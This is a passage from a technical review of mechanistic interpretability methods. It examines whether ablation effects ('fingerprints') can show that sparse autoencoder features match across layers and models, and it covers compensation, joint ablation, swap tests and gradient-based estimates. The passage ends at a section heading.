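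Log-odds don't correct for every difference between models. One model's logits may be more spread out than another's, which would make all its effects larger. Dividing each model's effects by their typical size over a random sample of its features would help with the output error. Causal similarity ignores overall size, but differences in confidence from text to text can still distort it. With raw probabilities, each model's largest effects would tend to come from the texts on which that model was unsure, and those texts may differ between models.

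Differences in depth are harder to correct for. Noël found that ablating an early-layer feature affects later tokens much more than ablating a late-layer one, so two features with the same role at different depths may have different fingerprints. Layer 10 could also be near the middle of one model and near the start of another. Ognev and colleagues took activations from about 85% of the way through each model, which is reasonable but doesn't guarantee that the layers have the same function.

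Models also differ in whether other components can compensate for a missing one, so two models can behave alike while depending on their parts to different degrees. McCann trained copies of a tiny model to check nested brackets, with the same input and output weights in every copy. The copies gave nearly identical outputs, but the effects of ablating each of ten components, such as attention heads, correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69 between copies. Multiplying one copy's effects by a constant can't fix this, because it leaves the correlation unchanged.

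### Early comparisons across models

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., 2023) compared features from two one-layer models by measuring how well their activations correlated and how similar their direct weights on the output logits were. A feature's direct weight on a logit is the amount that each unit of its activation adds to that logit without passing through further layers.

In a one-layer model, comparing two features' direct weights to the logits is close to comparing the effects of ablating them. No later layers transform a feature's contribution, so removing the feature changes the logits by roughly its activation strength times its direct weights. The formula for linear later layers then applies almost exactly, and the causal similarity is about equal to the activation similarity times the cosine between the two lists of weights. In a deeper model, direct weights would miss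 any effect a feature has through the layers in between.

*Towards Universality* (Wang et al., 2025) matched features between a Transformer, the usual type of language model, and Mamba, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. It compared the features' activations rather than their effects. Ognev and colleagues add that this kind of matching requires a shared tokenizer and matches only a minority of features.

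### One dictionary for four models

Ognev and colleagues avoid having to match features by training one dictionary of 32,768 features for Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, so feature 12, for example, has a different direction in each. During training, the same features are active in all four models at each aligned piece of text, and each model's activation strengths must also help reconstruct the other models' activations. This pushes feature 12 toward the same role in all four.

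The activations agree well across models. When active features were selected separately for each model, a typical feature's activation strengths had a correlation of 0.79, compared with only 0.43 for the best matches between separately trained SAEs. But training rewarded this agreement, which partly explains it. Similarity of effects is a more independent test because training didn't reward it.

The features' effects agree much less between models. For 100 features, the researchers used four scores to rate how well a written description fitted the feature in each model. The three scores for the description's clarity and its fit to the activations had correlations of about 0.92 between models. The fourth, which measures whether changing the feature changes the described behavior, had a correlation of only 0.37. Noise in the fourth score could explain some of the gap. If its reliability were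 0.41 in each model, a true correlation of 0.9 would appear as 0.37.

The researchers also gave each feature an output score, which reflects how strongly it affects what the model writes. These scores had an average correlation of 0.48 between models. But each score is a single number, so the correlation doesn't show whether the models write similar things.

In a third test, Ognev and colleagues compared the words each feature promotes. They selected 280 features, mostly ones that all the models used in similar ways. They added each feature's direction to the activations at four times its usual strong level and listed the 30 tokens whose logits rose most on average. The median overlap between two models' lists was 0.19, where 1 means identical lists, compared with 0.00 for mismatched features. The true agreement may be higher, because translations don't count as matches. For a feature about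 layers of rock, Gemma 3's list included "sedimentary" while Qwen3's had Chinese equivalents.

This is good evidence that many of the shared features push the models toward related words. But the researchers added the direction whether or not the feature was active and then averaged over texts, so they didn't compare ablation fingerprints. The recipe and weather features, which share a direction but are active in different places, would do well on a test like this. Ognev and colleagues describe the functional alignment as partial and don't claim that the shared features are causally equivalent.

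They also tried steering the models' writing with 12 of the features. Adding a feature at its usual strong level made the described concept appear more often in all four models, by 16 to 22 percentage points on average, while random features changed the rate by at most 4 points. But features that detect particular tokens, such as the names of months, had no such effect at any strength. Even when such features match perfectly in activation, this kind of test may show no effect to compare.

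### Effect signatures in medical models

Features of models with different vocabularies can be compared by how removing them changes task scores. Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, compared RadVLM, LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne, three models that write chest X-ray reports. They removed one feature at a time, had the model write reports on 100 X-ray studies, and used another language model to count four kinds of error: false findings, missing findings, wrong locations and wrong severity. The average change in each count per report gives a signature of four numbers. One RadVLM feature has the signature (0.15, 0.37, −0.08, 0), so removing it led to 37 more missing findings and 8 fewer wrong locations per 100 reports.

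Nooralahzadeh and colleagues compared groups of features rather than pairing individual ones. They listed features whose removal increased errors, called boost features because strengthening them should help, and features whose removal reduced errors, called suppress features. At each of four layers, they averaged the signatures of up to 100 features from each list and compared the averages between models. The cosines were 0.91 to 0.95 for boost features but as low as 0.25 for suppress features, between LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne. The researchers conclude that the models share ways of writing good reports but go wrong in different ways.

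The high cosines are weaker evidence than they seem. Short fingerprints match easily by chance, and choosing features whose removal increases errors pushes the averages toward positive numbers. Any two lists of positive numbers have a positive cosine. It is 0.67 even for (1, 2, 3, 4) and (4, 3, 2, 1), which are in opposite order. Removing almost any feature may also damage the reports in the same general way. At layer 24 of RadVLM, removing 494 of the 500 candidate features increased false findings. The fingerprints of randomly chosen features would show how much similarity to expect from this general damage alone.

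The low cosines for suppress features are also hard to interpret. Removing one of these features often reduces one kind of error and increases another, so the changes can cancel in the average and leave mostly noise. The confidence intervals don't resolve this, because they reflect only the variation between the four layers, not the uncertainty from using 100 reports.

Even if two models had similar average signatures, their individual features could differ. Suppose one model has two features with signatures (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has two features that both have the signature (0.5, 0.5). The average is (0.5, 0.5) in both models, but no feature in one has the same signature as a feature in the other.

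### Translation features in two Gemma models

In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested individual features in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B. They looked for features that were often active at key points in translation prompts, such as just before the source text, and whose removal changed the model's activations in a consistent direction. They ran this search for four combinations of source, target and prompt language. In each model, 22 features passed all four searches, though the equal counts are a coincidence.

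The researchers then removed or doubled each feature at the last token of the prompt and scored the results on 862 passages with COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. A feature that helps the model start translating should raise the score when doubled and lower the score when removed. One feature in each model stood out. In Gemma 2, doubling feature 5717 of layer 10 raised the score by 2.3 to 5.2 points in the four original settings, and removing it lowered the score by 0.5 to 5.9. In Gemma 3, doubling feature 2456 of layer 20 raised the score by 0.6 to 2.2 points, and removing it lowered the score by 3.3 to 4.2.

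The pattern also held in most of the 23 language settings tested. In all 23, doubling the Gemma 2 feature helped and removing it hurt. Doubling the Gemma 3 feature gave a significant improvement in 19, and removing it hurt in 22.

Ablation alone would not have picked out these two features. In Gemma 3, removing feature 273 of layer 12 lowered the score by 10 to 20 points, far more than removing feature 2456 did. But doubling feature 273 also lowered the score, so the model may just depend on having it at its normal strength. In Gemma 2, removing feature 348 of layer 25 lowered the score by 9 to 12 points in three settings but raised it by 3 in the fourth.

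The result is less clear-cut in Gemma 3 than in Gemma 2. In Gemma 2, only one feature raised the score when doubled and lowered it when removed in all four original settings. In Gemma 3, feature 2456 and six others did. Feature 2456 stands out because its effects were generally larger.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that doubling helps Gemma 3 less because it already translates better and has less room to improve. We can check how much the starting point matters by using their counts of failed translations, which are outputs that weren't clearly in the target language. The table shows the failure rate before and after removing each model's feature. We calculated the changes in log-odds from the published percentages.

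| Languages (prompt language) | Gemma 2 failures | Gemma 3 failures | Gemma 2 log-odds change | Gemma 3 log-odds change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese (English) | 35.6% → 52.9% | 10.6% → 18.3% | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Chinese to English (Chinese) | 15.8% → 17.2% | 6.1% → 9.3% | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Chinese to Japanese (English) | 25.1% → 40.4% | 5.3% → 10.0% | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Chinese to Japanese (Chinese) | 36.0% → 47.9% | 5.5% → 9.2% | 0.49 | 0.55 |

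In percentage points, removal has two to three times as large an effect in Gemma 2 as in Gemma 3 in every setting except Chinese to English. In log-odds, the effects in those three settings are nearly equal. Doubling still has a smaller effect in Gemma 3 in three of the four settings, even in log-odds. The models' different starting points therefore explain much of the gap for removal but not all of the gap for doubling.

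These results support the claim that each model has a feature that helps it start translating. They don't show that the two features have matching fingerprints, since many features could improve a score when doubled and lower it when removed. Both models translated the same passages, so a stricter test would be fairly easy. Researchers could check whether removing each model's feature causes translation to fail on the same passages, after accounting for how likely each passage was to fail anyway.

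### How strong a claim does each comparison allow?

| What researchers compare | Strongest claim a match supports |
|---|---|
| Activations on aligned text | The two features respond to the same text |
| Direct weights on the output | They push the output in the same direction, if later layers do little |
| Tokens promoted by adding each direction | The directions have related effects at the strength tested |
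| Average signatures of feature sets | The sets have similar average effects on the task |
| Response of a task score to removal and doubling | Each model has a feature that supports the task |
| Ablation effects on each aligned input | The two features have similar effects on those inputs |

None of these cross-model studies made the comparison in the last row. Ognev and colleagues have most of what they need for it, since their features already come in matched sets and their texts are aligned. They would still have to ablate each feature where it is active and compare the changes in log-odds for a common list of words. Until someone does this, we have reasonable evidence that different models contain features with related roles, but not that the effect of removing a feature from one model predicts the effect of removing its counterpart from another.

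## What does a matching fingerprint prove?

A matching fingerprint proves that removing either of two features changes the output in much the same way on the inputs tested. It doesn't prove that the features would match on other text, but more fingerprints can test that. Ablating one feature at a time can't show that the features play the same part in the model's computation.

### From similar effects to the same mechanism

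The claims in this table get stronger from top to bottom:

| Claim about two features | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Removing either has a similar effect on the tested inputs | Matching fingerprints |
| Removing either has a similar effect on new inputs | Matching fingerprints on other kinds of text |
| Either can replace the other | An unchanged output when one feature's contribution takes the place of the other's |
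| They behave alike when other features also change | Matching effects while the researcher removes or amplifies other features |
| They work by the same mechanism | The same causes, intermediate steps and results |

Matching fingerprints are some evidence for the claim about new inputs. If two features have similar effects on all 64 randomly chosen inputs, we can be 95% confident that they differ on less than 5% of inputs from the same source, because a higher rate would probably have produced at least one difference among the 64. This calculation doesn't cover text from another source, where even a change of wording can matter.

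In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) tested this on GPT-2 small with prompts like "When Mary and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", where the answer is "Mary". An SAE trained on such prompts had features for individual names, each strongly active when its name was the answer. Munigety ablated ten of these features one at a time and measured the effect on the margin, the answer's logit minus the other name's logit. On prompts where a feature's name was the answer, ablating that feature lowered the margin by 0.89 on average.

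With new places and objects in the prompts, the average drop was 0.79. With a new sentence structure ("it was Tom who handed…"), it was only 0.42, although the features were almost as active as before. The drop shrank from 0.92 to 0.74 for the "Mary" feature and from 0.85 to 0.08 for the "Sid" feature. So two features with similar-sized effects under one wording had very different effects under another, and their activations did not predict the difference.

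The stronger claims need other experiments, because a fingerprint is made by ablating one feature at a time and usually recording only the output. It doesn't test whether one feature can replace another, or what happens when both are changed together. Three small circuits show what a fingerprint can miss.

### Three small circuits

The first circuit is a chain in which feature A in an early layer activates feature B in a later layer, and B raises the logit of the correct answer. Suppose A has a strength of 2, B copies that strength, and B adds 2 to the logit per unit of strength, for a total of 4. Removing A reduces B to zero, so removing either feature lowers the logit by 4. Yet the features do different jobs, since A might detect something in the text while B turns it into a prediction.

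As long as A affects the output only through B, and B gets its strength only from A, the fingerprints agree on every input, so testing more inputs won't tell the features apart. We have to look inside the model, where removing A changes B's strength from 2 to 0 but removing B leaves A's strength at 2.

In another circuit, the answer needs two features together. On the prompt "The capital of France is", a "France" feature and a "capital" feature each have a strength of 1, and the logit of "Paris" rises by 4 times the product of their strengths. Removing either feature makes the product zero, so "Paris" loses 4. Prompts that change only the country or only the question separate them:

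| Prompt | Answer | Effect of removing "France" | Effect of removing "capital" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is | Paris | −4 | −4 |
| The capital of Japan is | Tokyo | 0 | −4 |
| The currency of France is | euro | −4 | 0 |

The causal similarity is 1 on the first prompt alone, but 16/32 = 0.5 over all three. Using a hundred more questions about the capital of France instead of the other two prompts would have left it at 1, so the variety of the inputs matters more than their number. Recording more of the output could also help. With the "France" feature ablated, a real model might still give high logits to other capitals, such as London, whereas with the "capital" feature ablated, it might give high logits to other French words. A fingerprint with only the logit of "Paris" would not capture this difference.

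In the last circuit, two features back each other up. Each sends a signal of 4, and the logit rises by the larger of the two signals. Removing both features lowers the logit by 4, but removing only one doesn't change it, because the other still sends 4. Each feature's fingerprint is therefore all zeros, like that of a feature the model never uses, so their causal similarity is undefined.

None of these problems can arise if the two dictionaries describe the same layer of the same model and the two features make equal contributions on every input. Removing either feature then leaves the same activation, so all later computation is the same, including any compensation by later layers. The problems can arise when the contributions differ but the fingerprints match, or when the features come from different layers or models.

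### Do such circuits occur in language models?

For chains and combinations, the evidence is mostly correlational. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, compared SAE features in adjacent layers of GPT-2 small on 10 million tokens. Some features continued almost unchanged from layer to layer. One feature, for words like "panic", continued through the first six layers, and at each step its activations had a correlation of at least 0.96 with those of its counterpart in the next layer. But more than half of the features had no counterpart that close, and in later layers about 80% had none.

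Balcells and colleagues also found a feature for Estonia that seems to depend on two earlier features, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. Each of the earlier features was active on at least 99.9% of the tokens where the Estonia feature was. Another feature, for the word "Life", was active almost every time either of two earlier features was. These patterns look like the France–capital circuit and the backup circuit, but they don't prove that one feature causes another to activate. In their ablation checks, the correlation between two features only weakly predicted the effect of removing the earlier one.

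The evidence for compensation comes from ablations. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a seven-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts. They took one attention layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and replaced its output with its output on other prompts. They then compared the fall in the top answer's logit with the layer's direct effect, which is the amount its output had added to that logit without passing through later layers.

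The logit usually fell by less than the direct effect, because later layers changed what they contributed. In the middle of the model, these changes offset about 70% of the direct effect. A component that had contributed 4 to a logit would therefore appear to contribute only 1.2.

Two kinds of change were responsible. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more after the ablation, as in the backup circuit. Late feedforward layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3, even though no other component has replaced what the early one added. A small effect can therefore mean that a component has a backup or that another component usually cancels most of what it adds.

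Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) on ordinary text and found compensation in several model families. The amount varied greatly between tokens, from hardly any to more than the head's original contribution, in which case the model did better without the head. If features behave the same way, some of the variation in a fingerprint comes from how the rest of the model responds to the ablation.

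Part of the compensation is a side effect of normalization. Before computing the logits, a model divides its final vector by a number that grows with the vector's length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by less and the remaining contributions grow. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and the ablation makes everything else 2% larger. The other 9.5 grows to 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling accounts for up to about 30% of the compensation on average, though they warn that the figure is imprecise.

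Rushing and Nanda suspect that much of the rest could also come from putting the model in a state that no real text would produce. They recommend either holding the normalization fixed or avoiding zero ablation, which changes the vector's length the most. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats an ablation as a dose whose size depends on the replacement value, and compares setting a component to zero with setting it to its average.

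Layers also counteract each other without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The cosine between the contributions of adjacent layers averaged about −0.2. When the researchers doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed that contribution, the next layer sometimes pushed in its direction instead.

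They found no such pattern in GPT-2 or in Microsoft's Phi models. This doesn't mean GPT-2 lacks compensation, since earlier work had found backup heads in it.

All these experiments ablated attention heads or whole layers. An SAE feature usually contributes much less, so later layers may respond differently to its removal.

### The GPT-2 name features

Munigety's experiment seems to be direct evidence of redundancy between features. In the main ablation test, removing one name feature lowered the margin by an average of 0.67 on prompts with that name as the answer and hardly changed it on other prompts. Removing fifteen features together lowered the average margin over all prompts from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still answered correctly 98.4% of the time. Munigety concludes that the model has redundant pathways for this task.

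That may be true, but the joint ablation is weak evidence for it. Each of the ten features listed in the paper is for a different name, so removing all ten removes at most one feature for the answer to any given prompt. If the 16 names in the test are the answer equally often, and removing each feature lowers the margin by 0.67 on prompts whose answer is its name, then removing all ten should lower the average margin across all prompts by 0.67 × 10/16 = 0.42. The observed drop was 0.39, which is about what we would expect from adding up the effects of removing each feature separately, so we can't tell whether any of them had a backup.

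The model could keep answering correctly because none of the ten listed features supplied as much as a third of the average margin. The rest must come from elsewhere in the activation or from later layers. These may contribute whether or not the feature is there. To test for a backup, a researcher would have to remove several features that support the same name on the same prompt, and check whether the margin falls by more than the sum of the drops from removing each feature alone.

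### What does a mismatch prove?

A mismatch that recurs on new inputs and is larger than we would expect from noise shows that removing one feature does not have the same effect as removing the other. If both features come from dictionaries for the same layer of one model, it also shows that their contributions differ in a way that affects the output, because removing equal contributions would have had equal effects.

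A mismatch doesn't prove that the features have nothing in common. One of them may be split into several features in the other dictionary, in which case removing all the pieces together should restore the match. The features may also be interchangeable even though their ablations differ. Suppose a logit equals a signal up to a maximum of 4, and the activation contains a signal of 10. A feature in one dictionary accounts for all 10, and its counterpart in another accounts for 5. Removing the first lowers the logit from 4 to 0, while removing the second leaves a signal of 5, so the logit stays at 4. Yet replacing either contribution with the other would also leave the logit at 4.

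When the two features are in different models, a mismatch can also come from different amounts of redundancy. Suppose each feature contributes 4 to a logit, but later layers in the second model restore 70% of the loss when the feature is ablated. Ablation then changes the logit by −4 in the first model and −1.2 in the second. If this happens on every prompt, the causal similarity is still 1, but the output error is (2.8/4)² = 0.49, so the pair fails Li's test. If the second model instead restores all of the loss on half the prompts and none on the rest, the causal similarity also falls, to 0.71.

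We can check this explanation by holding all later layers at their normal outputs while removing each feature. That leaves only the direct effects, which compensation can't change. If the direct effects match, the original mismatch likely arose because later layers compensated differently for the two removals. The check works best for features in late layers. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large overall effects but almost no direct effect on the logits, so holding later layers fixed would hide most of what early features do.

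### Stronger tests

The table shows the final logit in each of the three circuits after various interventions. A and B are the two features. In the middle column, they are "France" and "capital".

| Intervention | Chain | France and capital | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Remove A | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Remove B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Double A | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Remove A, hold B at its normal strength | 4 | 0 | 4 |
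| Remove B, hold A at its normal strength | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Joint ablation reveals the circuit with a backup, where removing both features causes a loss of 4 even though the separate losses add up to 0. In the other two circuits, the joint loss is also 4, but the separate losses add up to 8. In a real model, a joint loss well above the sum suggests that the components can substitute for each other. A joint loss well below the sum suggests that they lie on the same path or that the answer depends on both.

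It is hard to know which features to remove together. If 64 features are active at a token, each could be removed with any subset of the other 63, and there are more than nine quintillion such subsets. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) narrows the search by removing a primary set of components first and then looking for others that become more important. To check how much another component was compensating, it holds that component at its output from the intact model and measures the additional loss. In eight models, completing a set of attention heads with heads selected by this method worked better than completing it with random ones.

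To compare features from two dictionaries, we would run two ablations, each removing the suspected backup and one of the features, and compare their effects. Removing both matched features together would be a mistake if the dictionaries describe the same layer, because their contributions may represent the same part of the activation and the ablation could subtract it twice.

Amplification can also reveal a backup. Doubling either feature in the backup circuit raises the logit to 8, which shows that an apparently idle feature can affect the output. But the size of the increase is hard to interpret because later layers may counteract it. Patrawala and colleagues found that as they scaled a layer's contribution up to twice its normal size, the next layer's offsetting effect grew roughly in proportion. If this effect is stronger in one model than in another, doubling the same kind of feature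 could have very different results in the two models.

Swapping tests directly whether one feature can replace the other. With *h* as the original activation, and with strengths *a*₁ and *a*₂ and decoder directions *d*₁ and *d*₂, the later layers run on:

*h′* = *h* − *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂

If two features are interchangeable, replacing one with the other should leave the output the same. When the later layers are linear, the swap changes the output by *δ*₁ − *δ*₂, the difference between the two ablation effects, so the relative squared size of the change is exactly Li's output error. Real layers are not linear, so swapping can give information that the ablations don't. For example, replacing "France" with a second copy of "capital" gives strengths of 0 and 2, whose product is 0, so the model loses "Paris". The swap therefore distinguishes the features on a single prompt where their ablations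 match. Features can still pass the swap test by accident if a backup hides the damage, so we should repeat the test with likely backups removed.

An interchange intervention tests what information a component carries by copying its state from one prompt to another. If we copy the strengths of the country features from "The capital of France is" into "The capital of Japan is", the answer should change from "Tokyo" to "Paris". Copying the "capital" feature between these prompts should not change the answer, because both are about capitals.

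A component can matter to a task and still fail this kind of test. *Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026) identified four attention heads in Gemma 4 31B that attended to matching words in English. The same heads were also important when a small added interface used part of the model for tasks such as copying bits. But copying a single head's state from one input to another did not transfer the information that head seemed to be matching. Removing all four heads also barely hurt another trained version on a recall task, probably because that version relied on different heads.

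### Can any test identify the mechanism?

Several different explanations of a network can all score perfectly on interchange interventions. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking separately for each input being 1 while the other is 0.

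The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could search it thoroughly. They found 85 subnetworks that gave the correct answers on their own. On average, the neurons in each subnetwork could be interpreted as logic gates in 535.8 ways. The researchers also looked for ways to match the steps of two candidate algorithms to parts of the network. They found 159 that passed every interchange intervention, including at least one for each algorithm.

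Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of all the networks had only one perfect placement. Networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer valid explanations, probably because they had less spare capacity, but the improvement leveled off after four tasks.

These networks are far smaller than language models. Méloux and colleagues accept that the result may not carry over, but they argue that someone would have to show why the problem should disappear at scale. The problem is also less serious for comparing two features than for explaining what either one does, because we can find that two features respond alike to every intervention we try without knowing which of several algorithms the model uses. But two different mechanisms could pass the same tests, so matching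 responses don't prove that the features work by the same mechanism.

### Why use fingerprints, then?

Fingerprints are useful because they can rule out a match with little computation, since comparing two features takes three runs of the model per input. If the effects clearly differ, a researcher who hoped to reproduce an ablation's effects by ablating the other feature doesn't need to search for backups or compare algorithms.

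Ablation catches errors that activations alone would miss. Among Munigety's ten name features, "Sid" and "Eve" were the most selective. Selectivity here is the ratio of a feature's activity when its name is the answer to its activity when its name is the other one in the prompt. Yet removing "Sid" and "Eve" had the smallest effects, at 0.34 and 0.30, compared with 1.16 for "Jane", which was much less selective. Ten features are too few to establish a general trend, but they show why a clean activation pattern can't replace an ablation.

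Many uses don't require proof of a shared mechanism. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic standard under which an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control a model. For instance, someone who wants to suppress a behavior by ablating a replacement feature needs this to have the same effect as ablating the original on the prompts where they will use it. It wouldn't matter if the two features were successive steps in a chain, as long as nothing else in the model changed.

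Other components usually compensate only partly for an ablation, so ablating an important component still tends to have a measurable effect. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components matter far more than the rest, and that even a large reduction in their measured effects often won't change which ones stand out. The main exception is a feature with a nearly perfect backup, since ablating it alone changes almost nothing. Two fingerprints close to zero should therefore count as inconclusive rather than as a match until joint ablation or amplification shows whether either feature can affect the output.

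## How can thousands of features be screened cheaply?

Testing a dictionary of 16,384 features one at a time on 200 prompts takes up to 3.3 million ablations, each with its own run of the model. A second dictionary of the same size doubles that. Researchers can avoid most of this work by skipping ablations that can't change anything, estimating the other effects from derivatives, and running real ablations only on the features that look promising.

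### Skipping ablations that change nothing

The researcher can skip ablating a feature on prompts where it is inactive. In an SAE that keeps 64 features per token, a 20-token prompt activates at most 64 × 20 = 1,280 different features. Two hundred such prompts therefore require at most 256,000 ablations, about 8% of the number needed to ablate every feature on every prompt. Ablating at only one token per prompt reduces the total to 64 × 200 = 12,800.

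Long passages activate more features, but many ablations can still be skipped. In a typical Gemma Scope dictionary, Noël found that the median feature was active at 103 of the roughly 197,000 tokens in 384 passages. Even if those 103 tokens were all in different passages, the feature would not need to be ablated in the other 281.

The layers before the SAE also give the same result every time, so we can run them once, store the activations and restart from there. The time each test takes then depends on how many layers come after the SAE. In Li's timings, testing one pair of features on 500 images added 1.081 seconds in an encoder with six later layers to run, and 0.136 seconds in a different encoder with only one.

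### Estimating an effect without ablating

A derivative measures how much an output would change if we moved the activation slightly. Let *F* be one output number, such as the logit of "Paris". After an ordinary run of the model, a backward pass works from *F* back through the layers and computes its derivative with respect to every entry of the activation vector. These derivatives form the gradient *g*. The slope of *F* along a feature's decoder direction *d* is *g* · *d*, and ablation moves the activation by −*a d*, where *a* is the activation strength. This gives the gradient estimate:

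estimated effect = −*a* (*g* · *d*)

For example, if the strength is 3, the direction is (1, 0) and the gradient is (0.5, −1), the slope is 0.5 and the estimated effect is −1.5. The estimate is exact if the later layers are linear.

The gradient depends on the model and the text but not on the SAE. One backward pass therefore lets us estimate each feature's effect on *F* at each token, in both dictionaries if they describe the same layer. Each estimate then requires only a dot product. To estimate the effect of removing a feature at several tokens, we add its estimates at those tokens.

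Each output number needs its own backward pass, so 20 numbers on 200 prompts take 4,000 passes. A backward pass takes roughly as much compute as two ordinary runs, so the total is far less than for 256,000 ablations per dictionary. The saving is much smaller with one token per prompt, which requires only 12,800 ablations, so in that case it may be simpler to run the real ablations.

KL divergence doesn't work as the output measure because it is at its minimum before the ablation, so its slope there is zero, and so is every gradient estimate of it. Logits, log-probabilities and differences between logits don't have this problem. The researcher can also use random weighted sums of all the logits, which avoids having to guess which words matter. Twenty such sums per prompt preserve the cosine between two features' effects with an error of very roughly 0.2 on one prompt and 0.04 over 40 prompts.

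Unlike a backward pass, a forward derivative estimates the change in every logit, but for only one feature on one prompt. It takes about as much compute as the ablation it approximates, so running the real ablation is usually better.

We should multiply the strength by the slope on each prompt before averaging. Suppose a feature has a strength of 4 on one prompt, where the slope is 0, and a strength of 0 on another, where the slope is 1. The estimated effect is zero on both prompts, but using the average strength of 2 and the average slope of 0.5 would give an effect of −1. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* proves that the difference is the covariance between strength and slope, and reports that this covariance was larger than the product of the averages for a substantial share of the features tested.

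### Where gradient estimates fail

The general technique, attribution patching, dates from work by Neel Nanda in 2022 and Syed and colleagues in 2023. It estimates the effect of replacing a component's value with its value on another prompt, and ablation is the case where the replacement is zero. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) found attribution patching more accurate than the other fast approximations it tested, but identified two kinds of failure that make it miss important components. The paper presents an improved version that addresses both, and a way to bound the probability that this version still misses some.

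Saturation is one cause of missed effects. In the earlier example, a feature supplies a signal of 10 to a logit with a maximum of 4. Small changes to the signal don't change the logit, so the estimated effect is zero, although removing the feature lowers the logit by 4. Attention can saturate similarly when one token already receives nearly all of the weight.

Cancellation by later layers is another source of error. If ablating a feature directly causes a drop of 4 and later layers restore 2.8, the total effect is a drop of 1.2. An estimate that gets the direct part right but the restored part wrong by 20% would be off by 0.56, almost half of the total effect.

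Integrated gradients reduce the first problem by averaging the slope over several points between the original value and the replacement. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses ten points. In the saturation example, these are the whole numbers from 0 to 9. The slope is 1 at the first four and 0 at the other six, so the average is 0.4 and the estimated effect is −10 × 0.4 = −4, which is correct.

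Using ten points takes ten times as many backward passes, and sharing those passes between features can introduce a new error. Suppose two features each supply a signal of 5. Removing either one leaves a signal of 5, so the logit stays at 4 and the true effect is zero. If we shrink both features together so that one set of passes serves both, the average slope is again 0.4, and each feature gets an estimated effect of −2, which is half the loss from removing both. Shrinking one feature at a time would give the right answer here, but every feature would need its own ten passes.

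### How accurate are the estimates for SAE features?

Marks and colleagues compared estimated and exact effects on 30 prompts that required a verb to agree with a distant subject. The ordinary gradient estimates were generally good. The main exceptions were features of the first layer's feedforward network and of the activations in early layers, where the estimates were too low. Integrated gradients were considerably more accurate for those features. The results are shown in scatter plots, which show where the method fails but don't give an error rate.

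*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* compares gradient estimates with linear probes on four models, with one SAE each. The probes predict the output from a feature's activation without using derivatives. The first two rows of the table show how often each method correctly predicted whether an ablation would raise or lower the log-probability of the answer, excluding ablations with no effect. The last row counts the tasks on which the gradient correctly picked the feature with the largest effect under steering. To steer, the researchers added or subtracted a feature's direction, scaled to its highest observed strength.

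| | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient gave the right sign | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Probe gave the right sign | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |
| Gradient picked the strongest feature | 4 of 6 | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 4 of 4 |

The probes do worse than guessing partly because they use only the last token. They predict zero for any feature that is never active there, and a prediction of zero counts as wrong. The gradients' score of 91% to 97% is therefore more informative than the size of the gap between gradients and probes.

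Gradients can help estimate a feature's effect on the output when activations are a poor guide. In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A selection method based on activations ranked one feature first, but removing it barely changed this probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability to 40.3%, although it changed the activation only a quarter as much. The gradient estimates were close to the measured effects in both cases. The researchers chose this example after seeing the overall results.

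The estimates became unreliable when the researchers moved the activation by five times a feature's highest observed strength. Ablation never moves the activation by more than the feature's current strength, so this failure matters more for amplification tests.

These results support using gradients to decide which features to ablate. On new prompts, ablating sets of features chosen by gradient had larger average effects than ablating sets chosen by correlation or by probe, in every combination of model and task. But the feature ranked first by gradient was the strongest single feature on only 16 of 28 tasks, so a screen should keep several candidates rather than only the top one.

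None of this tests whether two estimated fingerprints agree when the real ones do. Suppose two features have identical effects, all of the same size, and 5% of each feature's estimated signs are wrong, with the errors independent between features. Their estimated causal similarity would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 instead of 1. In practice, the errors for two similar features on the same layer would mostly coincide, because both estimates use the same gradient and similar contributions. This would make the estimates more consistent, but it could also hide a real difference between the features.

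### Predicting matches from directions or contributions

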